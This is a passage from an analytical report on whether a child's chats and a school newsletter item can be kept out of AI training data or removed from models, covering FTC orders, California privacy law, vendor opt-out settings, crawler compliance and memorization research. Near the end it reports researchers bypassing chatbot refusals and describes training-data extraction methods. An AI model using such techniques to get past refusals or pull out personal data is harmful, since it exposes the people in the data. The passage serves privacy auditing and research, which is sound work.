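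In both cases the main proof that the models had been destroyed was a written statement the company had to send the FTC, sworn under penalty of perjury. The agency could ask for more information, but neither order required an outside expert to examine the companies' systems, and the FTC does not appear to have published any inspection of its own. The serious penalties for a false statement give a company a strong reason to tell the truth, but they do not help it identify which models to destroy if it has lost track of which ones used which data.

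The Amazon Alexa case of 2023 is the closest to the parent's situation, because it concerned deletion requests and speech models. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, partly to improve its speech recognition, and kept written transcripts after parents had asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon paid $25 million. The order required it to delete inactive child profiles and certain recordings and location data, and barred it from creating or improving models with data that people had asked it to delete. Of the five demands, the order addressed the stored record and future training but not existing weights, so Amazon did not have to destroy the models it had already trained.

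The FTC appears never to have ordered a company to destroy a large language model, though it began investigating OpenAI in 2023 and in September 2025 demanded information from seven companies about companion chatbots, including their effects on children. The wording of the Kurbo order would fit a language model, since a model fine-tuned on children's unlawfully collected chats is built partly with their data. But destroying a model to remove one child's influence also destroys everything else it has learned. The remedy is more plausible where a company knowingly trained on many children's data than where it unknowingly trained on 40 chats from a child using a parent's account.

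### The TikTok settlement

Recent enforcement against TikTok has not extended to trained models. In 2019 the FTC settled with Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, for $5.7 million. The accompanying consent decree, a court order, also required the company to take down every video made by a user under 13, and either to destroy the data it had improperly collected or to obtain parental consent (Constantin, 2026, *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*). The Justice Department sued TikTok in 2024, alleging among other things that the company had ignored parents' deletion requests and kept accounts it knew belonged to children (Ortutay, 2026, *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with Justice Department over children's privacy*).

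The parties announced a $400 million settlement on August 21, 2026. TikTok would pay $300 million at once and $100 million more if the court ended the 2019 decree. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026) praises the company's improved safeguards but mentions no deletion of data or models. *Statement on the DOJ's $400 million settlement with TikTok & ByteDance* (2026), from the campaign group Fairplay, objects that the deal places TikTok under no new obligations and would also free it from the old ones.

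Judge George Wu was unwilling to end the decree, which imposes reporting and record-keeping duties on TikTok until 2029. On September 18 he wrote in a tentative ruling that he needed more details to determine whether the settlement was a durable remedy. At a hearing three days later he said he would not end the decree just because the Justice Department asked him to, according to Law360's *'So What?'*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that he rejected the whole settlement, while Law360 and Shepardson report only that he objected to ending the decree.

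Neither the reported terms of the decree nor the government's account of the settlement mentions models, such as the system that recommends videos and learns from what people watch. If TikTok trained that system on data it collected unlawfully from children, it could pay the full $400 million and still keep the system. The Kurbo order therefore shows that the government can get models deleted in a children's privacy case, but not that it will normally ask for this.

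### California's deletion rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents of any age the right to have a business delete personal information it collected from them. A parent can make the request for a child. The law applies to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data volume, which the large AI companies easily exceed. The business normally has 45 days and can take another 45. It must pass the request on to its contractors and to anyone it sold the data to, unless notifying those buyers is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

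The CCPA's deletion right covers the chats, whoever typed them, because the company collected them from the family, but not the newsletter item, which the company collected from websites. The CCPA also excludes publicly available information, including information a business reasonably believes came lawfully from widely distributed media. Virginia's statute covers data obtained about a person as well as data the person provided, but it too excludes publicly available information.

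California's AB 1008, passed in 2024 and effective January 1, 2025, states that personal information can exist in various formats, from paper documents to "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information." The GDPR and COPPA contain no equally direct answer to the claim that a model contains only numbers. If a chatbot can produce the child's address from the chats, the address exists in the chatbot as personal information under California law.

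Whether the company must then change the weights depends on how AB 1008 fits with the deletion right, which the legislature did not change. California's regulations allow a business to comply by permanently and completely erasing the information from its existing systems, de-identifying it or aggregating it, with some leeway for backups. For a model that reproduces the address, this suggests retraining or unlearning. The company can answer that the amendment refers to AI *systems*, and that a system includes its filters. On this reading, if the filters reliably block the address, the system can no longer output it and so no longer holds it as personal information.

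For a chatbot on the company's own servers, that answer is plausible, though the amendment doesn't specify how much effort counts in deciding what a system is "capable" of. A filter that stops a direct question but fails on the hundredth rephrasing would be a weak defense. The answer fails for published weights, as it does under European law. A business might also rely on an exception for internal uses that match consumers' reasonable expectations, but it would have trouble showing that a family expects a chatbot to give a child's address to strangers. No court appears to have decided any of these points. The state's attorney general or its privacy agency would have to bring a case, since individuals can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches.

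California's Delete Act of 2023 makes deletion easier but applies to fewer companies. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use a state website to send one deletion request to every registered data broker. A data broker is a business that sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. The chatbot's maker has a direct relationship with the family, so it is not a broker with respect to the chats. Scraping the newsletter item does not make it one either, unless it also sells personal information. A request can stop a broker from selling the child's details to an AI developer in the future, but the developer does not have to retrain a model already trained on those details.

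### The child on a parent's account

The chats the company used to train its model came from an adult's account whose settings allowed training. If the service was for a general audience and nobody at the company knew that a child was typing, the company had no COPPA duties towards that child, and training on the chats probably did not violate the law. Without a COPPA violation, the FTC could not use COPPA to demand that the company destroy the model.

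From the day the parent's message arrives, the company actually knows that a child under 13 has used the account. It must delete the stored chats if the parent asks, and it cannot use them in another training run. It also needs verifiable parental consent before it collects more data from the child. The account's training switch is poor evidence of that consent, because the parent set it without a notice about children's data. In practice, the company may comply by closing the account to the child.

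Some developers employ people to read a sample of chats before fine-tuning. The company would be in a worse position if one of these reviewers had marked a conversation as a child's and the company had trained on it anyway, because it would have used the data with actual knowledge and without consent. An order like Kurbo's would then be possible, although the parent could only report the violation and hope that the FTC pursued it.

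In California, the parent should also send a CCPA request, which does not depend on what the company knew about the child's age. The parent can ask the company to delete everything in the account, which avoids having to prove who typed each question. A prompt that makes the chatbot reveal something from the chats would make the request much stronger, because under AB 1008 it is evidence that the AI system itself holds the information. If the parent has no such prompt, the company can delete the chats, leave the model unchanged and plausibly claim to have complied. For the newsletter item, the parent would do better to ask the school and the three websites to take it down, which would at least keep it out of later crawls.

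## Keeping a person's data out before training

If a company leaves the child's chats and the newsletter item out of a training run, nobody has to argue later about whether the weights contain them. The model may still produce a fact about the child that it learned or guessed from other text. Exclusion works only if the objection arrives in time and the company can find the right records. Chats are easier to find because they reach the company with an account attached.

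### Opt-out settings in four chat products

Most well-known consumer chatbots train on chats unless the user opts out. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which compiles vendors' own statements, listed 27 AI tools on December 2, 2026. Fifteen of them train by default, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. But OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu unless the customer agrees.

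Until 2025, Anthropic trained Claude on chats only if a user had switched on a setting that allowed it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that an August 2025 revision reversed this, so Anthropic may now use chats unless the user switches the setting off. Anthropic describes the setting as a choice, since it required existing users to select an option after October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude.

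The table is based on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and the sources on Meta discussed below the table.

| Product | Setting | Data from before the opt-out | Exceptions | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "Improve the model for everyone", on by default for personal accounts | OpenAI promises only to leave out new conversations | Conversations the user rates; sessions in a cybersecurity program called Daybreak | Saved chats remain until the user deletes them; temporary chats last up to 30 days |
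| Claude | Model improvement setting | Stored chats stay out of future runs, but not out of runs under way or finished models | Conversations the user rates; conversations flagged for safety | Up to 5 years in training pipelines with the setting on; up to 2 years for flagged chats |
| Gemini | "Keep activity" | Google promises to leave out future chats; chats that reviewers have read survive deletion | Feedback, along with the last 24 hours of chats | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years for reviewed chats |
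| Meta AI | Objection form in the EU and UK | An objection does not delete anything | Private messages that someone shares with the AI | Meta does not store Incognito Chats on its servers |

The third column matters most to a parent who acts after the child has used the chatbot but before the next training run. Anthropic promises to leave the 40 stored chats out of that run. OpenAI promises only that after an opt-out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models," so a parent with a ChatGPT account should also delete the old chats, because opting out does not delete them.

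Feedback can undo an opt-out for a single conversation. If a parent has opted out and their ten-year-old clicks the thumbs-up button under an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including anything the child typed earlier. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation, for up to five years, and may train on it after separating it from the user's ID. The child is unlikely to know that the button overrides the parent's choice.

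Safety review is another exception. If software flags a conversation as a possible violation of Anthropic's rules, the company may use it to train the internal models that detect harmful content, even if the user has opted out. It may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. A child's flagged chats could be among the most private, for example if they describe bullying or self-harm. A model that only sorts text into categories is less likely than a public chatbot to repeat them to a stranger.

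The settings also differ in what a user gives up. Someone who opts out of training in ChatGPT keeps the chat history. In Gemini, one switch controls both training and history, and turning it off also disconnects services such as Google Workspace. Even with the switch off, people at Google may read chats for safety, and the company still uses chats to create anonymized data for improving its services.

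A person may have to change more than one setting to opt out. ChatGPT has a separate control for voice recordings, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex has its own setting for the files and other context around a task. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to opt out in each browser they use.

Meta's opt-out terms depend heavily on where the user lives. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's interactions with its AI features, and it continuously adds new material. In October 2026, Cole tested the privacy settings with an American account for *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (2026). The objection options appeared when she connected through London but not from the United States, and the form then rejected her account. Users in Britain and the EU reported submitting the form and receiving approval by email. An AI ethics lecturer told PolitiFact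 that no federal law gives Americans a standardized right to opt out.

Sources conflict on whether the European objection covers chats with Meta AI. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training* (2025) says that Meta trains on these chats and that users have no way to object. But a copy of Meta's objection form that a user saved in 2025 covers both public posts and interactions with the AI. The authority may have been describing an earlier version. Meta treats an objection as separate from a request to delete personal information, so a European parent would need to make both.

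### How a company filters an account out of a training run

None of the four companies publishes its filtering software, but their terms suggest the general procedure. The company stores each chat with an account identifier and records the account's training setting. To prepare a training run, a program selects stored chats, looks up each account's setting and drops the chats of users who opted out. It can then remove the identifiers from the remaining chats. The company then filters the chats for sensitive data and removes duplicates, which leaves a fixed dataset for training the model.

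The order matters because a program cannot look up the setting for a chat that has lost its identifier. Suppose the company selects chats on March 1 and starts training on March 20, and the parent opts out on March 10. Anthropic says its setting doesn't affect "model training that has already started," which leaves open whether a run starts with the selection or with the first change to the weights. To honor the parent's request, the company would have to check the settings again just before March 20, using a key that connects the de-linked chats to their accounts.

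Such a key weakens de-identification, because anyone who obtains it can find out who wrote a chat. Without one, the company cannot act on later requests. Google, for example, disconnects Gemini chats from the user's account before outside reviewers read them, and says this is why deleting the account's activity does not delete those chats. Reviewers also write better answers for the model to learn from. An improved reply to the child's homework question could repeat details from the question, and a filter that removes only the original chat would miss that reply.

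The procedure can keep all of a person's chats out of the main training runs at almost no cost if the person opts out early and never clicks the feedback buttons. But it filters by account, and an account's chats often include information about people other than its owner.

### Private messages and other people's chats

Suppose the child's teacher pastes a class list with notes on each pupil into a chatbot and asks for seating suggestions. Whether the company may train on the list depends on the teacher's setting, and the parent has no say. Anthropic may use text that a user copies into a chat, though it excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive. Meta also collects what other people tell its AI about a user, according to Naidu's (2025) account of Facebook's privacy policy in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

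AI agents make the problem larger. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as answering email, and a user may give it access to an entire inbox. If the teacher did so, the agent could read years of messages from parents, most of whom would not know it existed.

In its *DPC statement on AI agents* of December 4, 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported that several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. They committed not to after discussions with the Commission, which considers such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and a violation of the GDPR. The Commission also obtained commitments from several companies not to train on special categories of data, such as health data, and is still in talks about this and other issues.

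The statement does not name the companies, and it reports commitments, not a formal decision that a court could review. It also covers only training, so an agent may still read a parent's email to carry out the teacher's request. Within these limits, excluding all private messages from training protects people whom an opt-out setting cannot protect. A parent who has never heard of the agent cannot object to it, and the teacher cannot reasonably ask every correspondent for permission.

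### Deleted chats and the New York Times order

Deleting a chat before a training run should keep it out of that run, but the chat may still exist. In the New York Times case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to keep deleted chats. The newspaper and other publishers wanted them as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The order covered consumer accounts and many API users, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing.

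OpenAI said it kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. Keeping a chat for a court does not permit a company to train on it, so the order prevented OpenAI from honoring deletion requests but not training opt-outs.

In November 2025 the court also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million de-identified chats from December 2022 to November 2024. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A training setting does not protect chats from such an order, because it limits only how the company uses them for its own models.

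### What a website can refuse

The newsletter item isn't linked to an account, so it is mainly up to the website to keep it out of training. The oldest way to do this is the robots.txt file, which names crawlers and lists the parts of the site each should avoid. For example, a site owner can refuse training by OpenAI by disallowing every page for its crawler, GPTBot. Google uses the same crawler for search and AI, so it offers a separate name, Google-Extended, that a site can disallow to refuse training of Gemini models and still appear in search results. The file can't block a crawler by itself, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to follow it.

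A 2019 European copyright directive generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved this use. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Rightholders can make it in robots.txt, in a page's metadata or through newer formats made for the purpose.

Both signals express the wishes of a site owner or rightholder. The school controls its website and probably holds the copyright in the newsletter, while the child mentioned in it controls neither. The school could block or admit every AI crawler regardless of what the family wants. Even people who publish their own work often lack control. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that many did not know about robots.txt or could not edit it on the platforms that hosted their work.

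A site owner may also give permission in a contract without noticing. In October 2026, Meta announced new terms for business accounts that would have let it train on websites connected to those accounts. After protests, it removed the word "train", and on November 5 *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026) reported that the terms were on hold. But *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that advertising terms still in force let Meta crawl advertisers' sites and use what it finds for training. A school that advertises its open day on Facebook could therefore have agreed to let Meta crawl its site for training, even if its robots.txt file disallows it.

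Forms for individuals are a partial remedy. Meta has one for people without an account, which the Hamburg authority says requires more detailed information and supporting documents. Anthropic accepts objections and deletion requests about its training data from people who have never used Claude, but it may ask for proof of identity and warns that the rights are limited and the process is complex.

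### Whether crawlers comply

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt files on websites at their university and monitored the server logs for 40 days, recording visits from 130 self-identified crawlers. Crawlers were less likely to comply with stricter instructions. Some kinds, including those that collect pages for AI search, rarely requested the file. The logs came from one institution, so the exact rates may differ elsewhere.

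TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that 13.26 percent of AI crawlers' requests in the second quarter of 2025 ignored robots.txt, up from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit has an interest in showing that voluntary signals like robots.txt fail. Its figures also include crawlers that fetch a page to answer one user's question, and some companies argue that robots.txt doesn't apply to these because a person made the request. Pages fetched this way may not be used for training, so the figures don't measure how much opted-out text enters training sets.

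Large companies' named training crawlers are probably more reliable than these averages, because site owners can recognize them and complain. Anthropic states that its crawler obeys robots.txt and does not bypass passwords or CAPTCHAs. But the company also trains on datasets gathered by others and may reuse existing material for newer models. If the school blocks Anthropic's crawler today, Anthropic may still get the item in a purchased dataset or have it from last year's crawl.

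### Apertus and the cost of exclusion

Apertus, a language model released in September 2025, shows that a developer can apply an opt-out to pages it already holds. Three Swiss public institutions, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, trained it in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Much of the text came from web crawls dating back to 2013, when hardly any site owners had thought about AI training.

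*Apertus* (2025), a technical report on a language model, describes applying opt-outs retroactively. The developers collected websites' robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, they removed its pages from all the earlier crawls too, so a refusal from 2024 also removed a page that Common Crawl had copied in 2016. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages, according to the report. The developers also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders, and changed the training loss to limit memorization. They published their data-processing code, so outsiders can inspect the rules they applied.

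This procedure is the best evidence that exclusion can work on the open web. A developer with a large archive can honor a site's refusal even if it came after the crawl, as long as it came before the next training set was prepared. If the school had blocked AI crawlers in February 2025, it would have been too late, and Apertus would have kept its pages.

Removing so much text could in principle make models worse. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured this effect as the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained on all the available web text and one trained only on sites that permit it. They used models with 1.5 billion weights and determined which sites gave permission from robots.txt files dated January 2025. They trained models from scratch in one set of experiments. In another, they continued training a model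 built on permitted text, this time with the refused text, to see what a developer would gain by adding it later.

The gap was close to zero percent for general knowledge but larger in specialized fields such as biomedicine, where leaving out the major publishers lowered performance. This is probably because many sites repeat general facts, so permitted pages can replace refused ones, while a few publishers hold much of the detailed medical literature.

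The result may not carry over to the largest models, which learn more rare facts and may suffer more when a fact's only source is removed. Refusals may also grow. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of web datasets, found that within a single year sites had put off limits about 5 percent of the tokens in C4, a common training dataset, and 28 percent of those from the most important and actively maintained sources. The gap was near zero in January 2025, but it could widen if many more good sources refuse.

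Individuals' requests, however, would remove little text even in large numbers. If a million people each had ten web items of 300 tokens removed, the developer would lose 3 billion tokens, or about 0.05 percent of the pretraining text of the smaller Olmo 3 model, far less than the 8 percent of English text excluded from Apertus's training data. Performance is therefore a poor reason to refuse such requests, and the main difficulty is finding the items.

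### Copies, retellings and old datasets

Suppose the school blocks AI crawlers in time. A filter like the one for Apertus removes the newsletter item at the school's address but leaves the copies on the three other websites, whose owners have not opted out. A developer could remove all four copies by grouping near-identical pages and dropping the whole group if any site in it has opted out. But then anyone could take a rival's article out of training data by copying it to a site that blocks crawlers. Counting only the original publisher's opt-out would prevent this, but the developer would need to know who published first, and crawl dates do not reliably show that.

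Grouping also fails for retellings. The classmate's family described the same school event in their own words, so software would not match their blog post to the newsletter item. To find the post, the developer would have to search for the child. Searching for the name alone would remove pages about everyone who shares it, and searching for the name together with the school would miss a post that uses a nickname. The developer would also have to keep a list of the child's details to exclude them from every later crawl. Storing the details in scrambled form would limit the search to exact matches.

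People may also disagree about whether the blog post should be kept out of the training data. The classmate's parents wrote it about their own family's day and may be happy for AI companies to use it. A website's refusal at least comes from whoever published the text. When the subject of a text objects and its author does not, the developer has to choose between them, and in Europe that choice again depends on the balancing of interests under the GDPR.

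Removing data from datasets that others have already downloaded is harder still. If a dataset consists of web addresses, like CommonPool, a page that the school takes down will be missing from every later download, though earlier copies survive. Taking the page down doesn't remove it from a dataset that contains the text itself. Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles, but that its archive files showed no sign of changes since 2016. Its director told him that the file format was meant to be unchangeable.

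A developer who downloads such an archive can still filter it, as the Apertus team did, but that filter checks robots.txt files, not whether pages have since been deleted. If the school deletes the newsletter item but leaves its robots.txt file unchanged, the developer has no sign that anyone objects, and the old copy stays in the training set. The parent should therefore ask the school and the three other websites to block AI crawlers as well as take the item down. To protect one child's data, each site would have to block those crawlers from the pages concerned, or from the whole site if a developer filters site by site.

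## What a model retains of one person's data

If the parent's request comes too late, both the chats and the newsletter item go into training. The pessimistic argument assumes that the weights then retain the child's data. Research on what people can recover from models supports that assumption for some texts but not for most. Much depends on how often a text occurs in the training data.

### Membership, influence, memorization and extraction

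A text is a member of the training set if the developer trained the model on it. A school newsletter item, for example, is a member if even one copy got through the data filters. A text has influence if the model's weights would have been different without it. Almost every member has some influence, but the newsletter item may only have made the model slightly better at predicting how school newsletters begin.

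A model has memorized a text if its weights encode that specific text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the model assigning an unusually high probability to the text's specific sequence of tokens. Extracting the text means prompting the model and getting the text back.

If someone can extract a text from a model, the model has memorized it, so the text must have been in the training set and influenced the weights. But a failed extraction does not show that a person's data was never there. Membership inference, a statistical test for whether a record was in the training set, is also a poor guide to which records can be extracted. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) reports experiments in which one such test was barely better than chance at identifying the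 training records that an attacker could extract.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, also distinguish extraction, in which a user sets out to obtain the text, from regurgitation, in which the model produces it regardless of the user's intent. A neighbor who types the child's name and school into a chatbot to get the text is attempting extraction. Regurgitation occurs when a stranger asks for a sample newsletter and receives the child's item.

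According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), some earlier estimates put the share of training sequences that models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent. An average like this doesn't show whether a model has memorized one particular newsletter item. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) therefore measured 200 books separately in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* and found that the memorized share varied greatly by book and by model.

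### The standard extraction test

Researchers usually test extraction on a passage of 100 consecutive tokens from a training text. They give the model the first 50 tokens and have it generate the next 50, always choosing the most probable token. The extraction succeeds if the generated tokens match the original exactly. A 300-token newsletter item has 201 possible starting points for such a passage.

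The test uses a long continuation, about 37 words, to rule out coincidence, since any capable model can finish a common phrase. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured the effect of length using OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. With continuations of only 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54 percent of the training passages, but also about 1.8 percent of the new ones, which it could not have memorized. With 50 tokens, it completed 0.74 percent of the training passages and almost none of the new ones. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticizes a study that credited models with reproducing up to 90 percent of a book based on matches as short as five words.

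The standard test can also miss a good deal. It uses only the most probable continuation, so it overlooks a text that the model produces once in a thousand attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.001 probability of reproducing a passage on each attempt, about 3,000 attempts give a 95 percent chance of extracting it at least once. Under exact matching, an attempt fails if even one comma differs. In *How much more extraction risk do we find* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues report significantly more extraction when they accept near-exact matches.

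For personal data, the main difficulty is length. A birthday or a street address takes far fewer than 50 tokens, so a model can reveal it without producing a match that counts. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues offer a way around this, which is to compare the text with similar texts that the model cannot have memorized. Suppose a tester writes 999 items about invented children and measures the probability that the model gives to each child's street after the same kind of prompt. If N is the number of invented items and k the number that score at least as high as the real one, the result is

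(k + 1) / (N + 1)

If the real street ranks above all 999 invented ones, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 1,000, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But the invented items must closely resemble the real one. The comparison is worthless if the child lives on Main Street and the invented children live on streets with unusual names.

The same team used a similar comparison to show how much a model can memorize that no one could extract in practice. They compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author that was not in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of the older book, but only 12.3 percent would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Such passages should matter little under a legal test that depends on what people are reasonably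 likely to obtain.

But the boundary can move if someone finds a better method. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, and it then reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

### Repetition in the Enron emails

The Enron emails, about half a million messages from a collapsed energy company, are public and full of real people's contact details. They are also part of the Pile, a public training dataset. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models trained on the Pile: Pythia with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, GPT-Neo with 125 million and 1.3 billion, and GPT-J with 6 billion.

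The team listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron part of the Pile. They then sent each model 5,000 prompts per run, using blank email headers, sentences that invite an address, or the opening words of real training emails. Over 63 runs, the models produced 1,843 of the addresses and 1,091 of the phone numbers.

The models also generated fake contact details, so outputs had to be checked against the list. In one setting, the larger GPT-Neo produced an average of 1,632 different strings resembling email addresses per run, of which only 27 were on the list.

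The table shows how many listed values came out at least once, grouped by how often they occur in the training data.

| Occurrences | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
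| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

The models revealed about one in 600 of the addresses that occur once and more than one in four of those that occur 50 times or more. An address can occur that often if it is in a signature that every reply quotes. Larger models also revealed more addresses. With blank headers, the smallest Pythia produced an average of 1 real address per run, the largest produced 263, and GPT-J produced 374.

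These counts are lower bounds. The team checked only Enron values, so a real address from elsewhere in the Pile did not count. They also did not target each address individually, and a more persistent attacker might obtain some of the 1,803 single-occurrence addresses that never appeared. However, a model can produce a real address by following the company's usual pattern of first and last names, so a match proves that a contact detail leaked but not that the model memorized it.

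The newsletter item would probably fall in the rows with low rates. Removing duplicates normally leaves one copy, and even repeating the best pages seven times, as the Olmo 3 team did, would keep the count below the point where the rates in the table rise steeply. But Makhlouf and colleagues counted how often a value occurred rather than how often a document did. If the child swims for the school every month, their name and school may occur together in dozens of different items, and no duplicate filter would merge those.

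### Why frequency sometimes predicts leakage poorly

The child's chats would more likely enter the model during fine-tuning, where how often something appears can be a much weaker guide to whether the model retains it. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. The models learned to write follow-up plans, so people's names appeared in their input but not in the text they had to produce.

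The team then prompted Llama 3.2 1B with the text before each name and the name's first letter. A name's frequency in the summaries explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the team raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) about tenfold. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and a name's usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency.

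To test the effect of repetition, Noor and colleagues put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into a fine-tuning set, each between 1 and 50 times, and then gave the models the text that came before each value. Llama 3.2 1B produced 16.4 percent of the values that occurred 5 times, 64.4 percent of those that occurred 10 times and 94.7 percent of those that occurred 20 times. Gemma 3 1B produced almost none of the values that occurred up to 10 times, but 61.7 percent of those that occurred 50 times. The team also tested Gemma 2 2B with the same 50 values at every repetition level. It produced none of them after one occurrence, 90 percent after 10 and 98 percent after 50.

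These results are compatible with the German study. Noor and colleagues isolated the effect of repetition by varying it while keeping the format the same. Szep and colleagues compared names that differed in many other ways, which can hide the effect of frequency. The Enron figures are also averages over thousands of values, so they show that frequent addresses are more likely to leak, but not which ones will. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) found the same pattern across 20 open models. Memorized text tends to be more frequent, but the models also memorized some rare sequences and failed to memorize some common ones.

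Szep and colleagues' counting method may also have weakened the relationship. For this comparison they counted any name from the dataset that the model produced, not only the correct one. By that measure the model produced 3,974 different names before training on the summaries and 4,453 afterwards. Many of these were presumably common German names that it could have produced for any patient, and their frequency in the summaries would have little to do with memorization.

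What the model retains from the 40 chats depends largely on what the developer trains it to produce. If the child mentions the same street in 20 chats and the model learns to predict whole conversations, the case resembles the experiment by Noor and colleagues. If the developer computes the loss only on the chatbot's answers, the street is only input, as the German names were, unless the chatbot repeated it in a reply. The chats would also make up a far smaller share of a commercial fine-tuning set than the sensitive values did in either experiment, so the percentages do not apply directly.

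### Books from four commercial models

Commercial chatbots are larger than most of the models in these experiments, and their developers train them to refuse some requests. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue and compared its output with the original, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the team had to bypass refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

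Researchers recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. The Gemini extraction cost about $2.44. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, as expected if the recovered text came from training.

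Most experiments with the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less of the text, even though the team had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to memorize heavily. The settings differed between models, so the percentages can't be used to rank them.

Even the 4 percent from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's general statement that its models do not retain copies of training data. But a bestseller appears on many web pages, in full or in quotation, while the newsletter item appears on four. So the book results show that a commercial model can hold long texts, but they don't show that it holds every text in its training set.

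### Ordinary prompts and newer models

Most chatbot users are not trying to extract training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how often models reproduce training text anyway. They used three models with public training data (Comma, DFM Decoder and OLMo 3 32B) and checked every output against that data.

With everyday sentences as prompts, 0.4 to 0.9 percent of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. The share was 1.4 to 2.8 percent with sentences closer to the training data, and 9.0 to 13.6 percent with the first 50 tokens of training documents.

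With no prompt, the share ranged from 1.9 percent to 41.4 percent, with OLMo 3 the highest. Most of the longest matches were boilerplate, such as software licenses, code and standard notices. However, 6.6 percent of Comma's unprompted outputs reproduced passages that occur only once in its training data. This is consistent with the low Enron rate for addresses that occur once, because a large training set contains so many unique passages that a model can regularly output some of them even though the chance for any particular one is tiny.

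These were base models, which had not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and that training could raise or lower the rates. Barmina and colleagues also did not test prompts that mention a document's topic without quoting it, which is the kind of prompt a curious neighbor would write about the child.

*Mimir* (2026) describes an audit of a smaller open model by the same method. The auditors gave the model 1,000 ordinary prompts in English and Danish. They found 50-token matches between its responses and one training document in each of two English comparisons, and none in the other comparisons.

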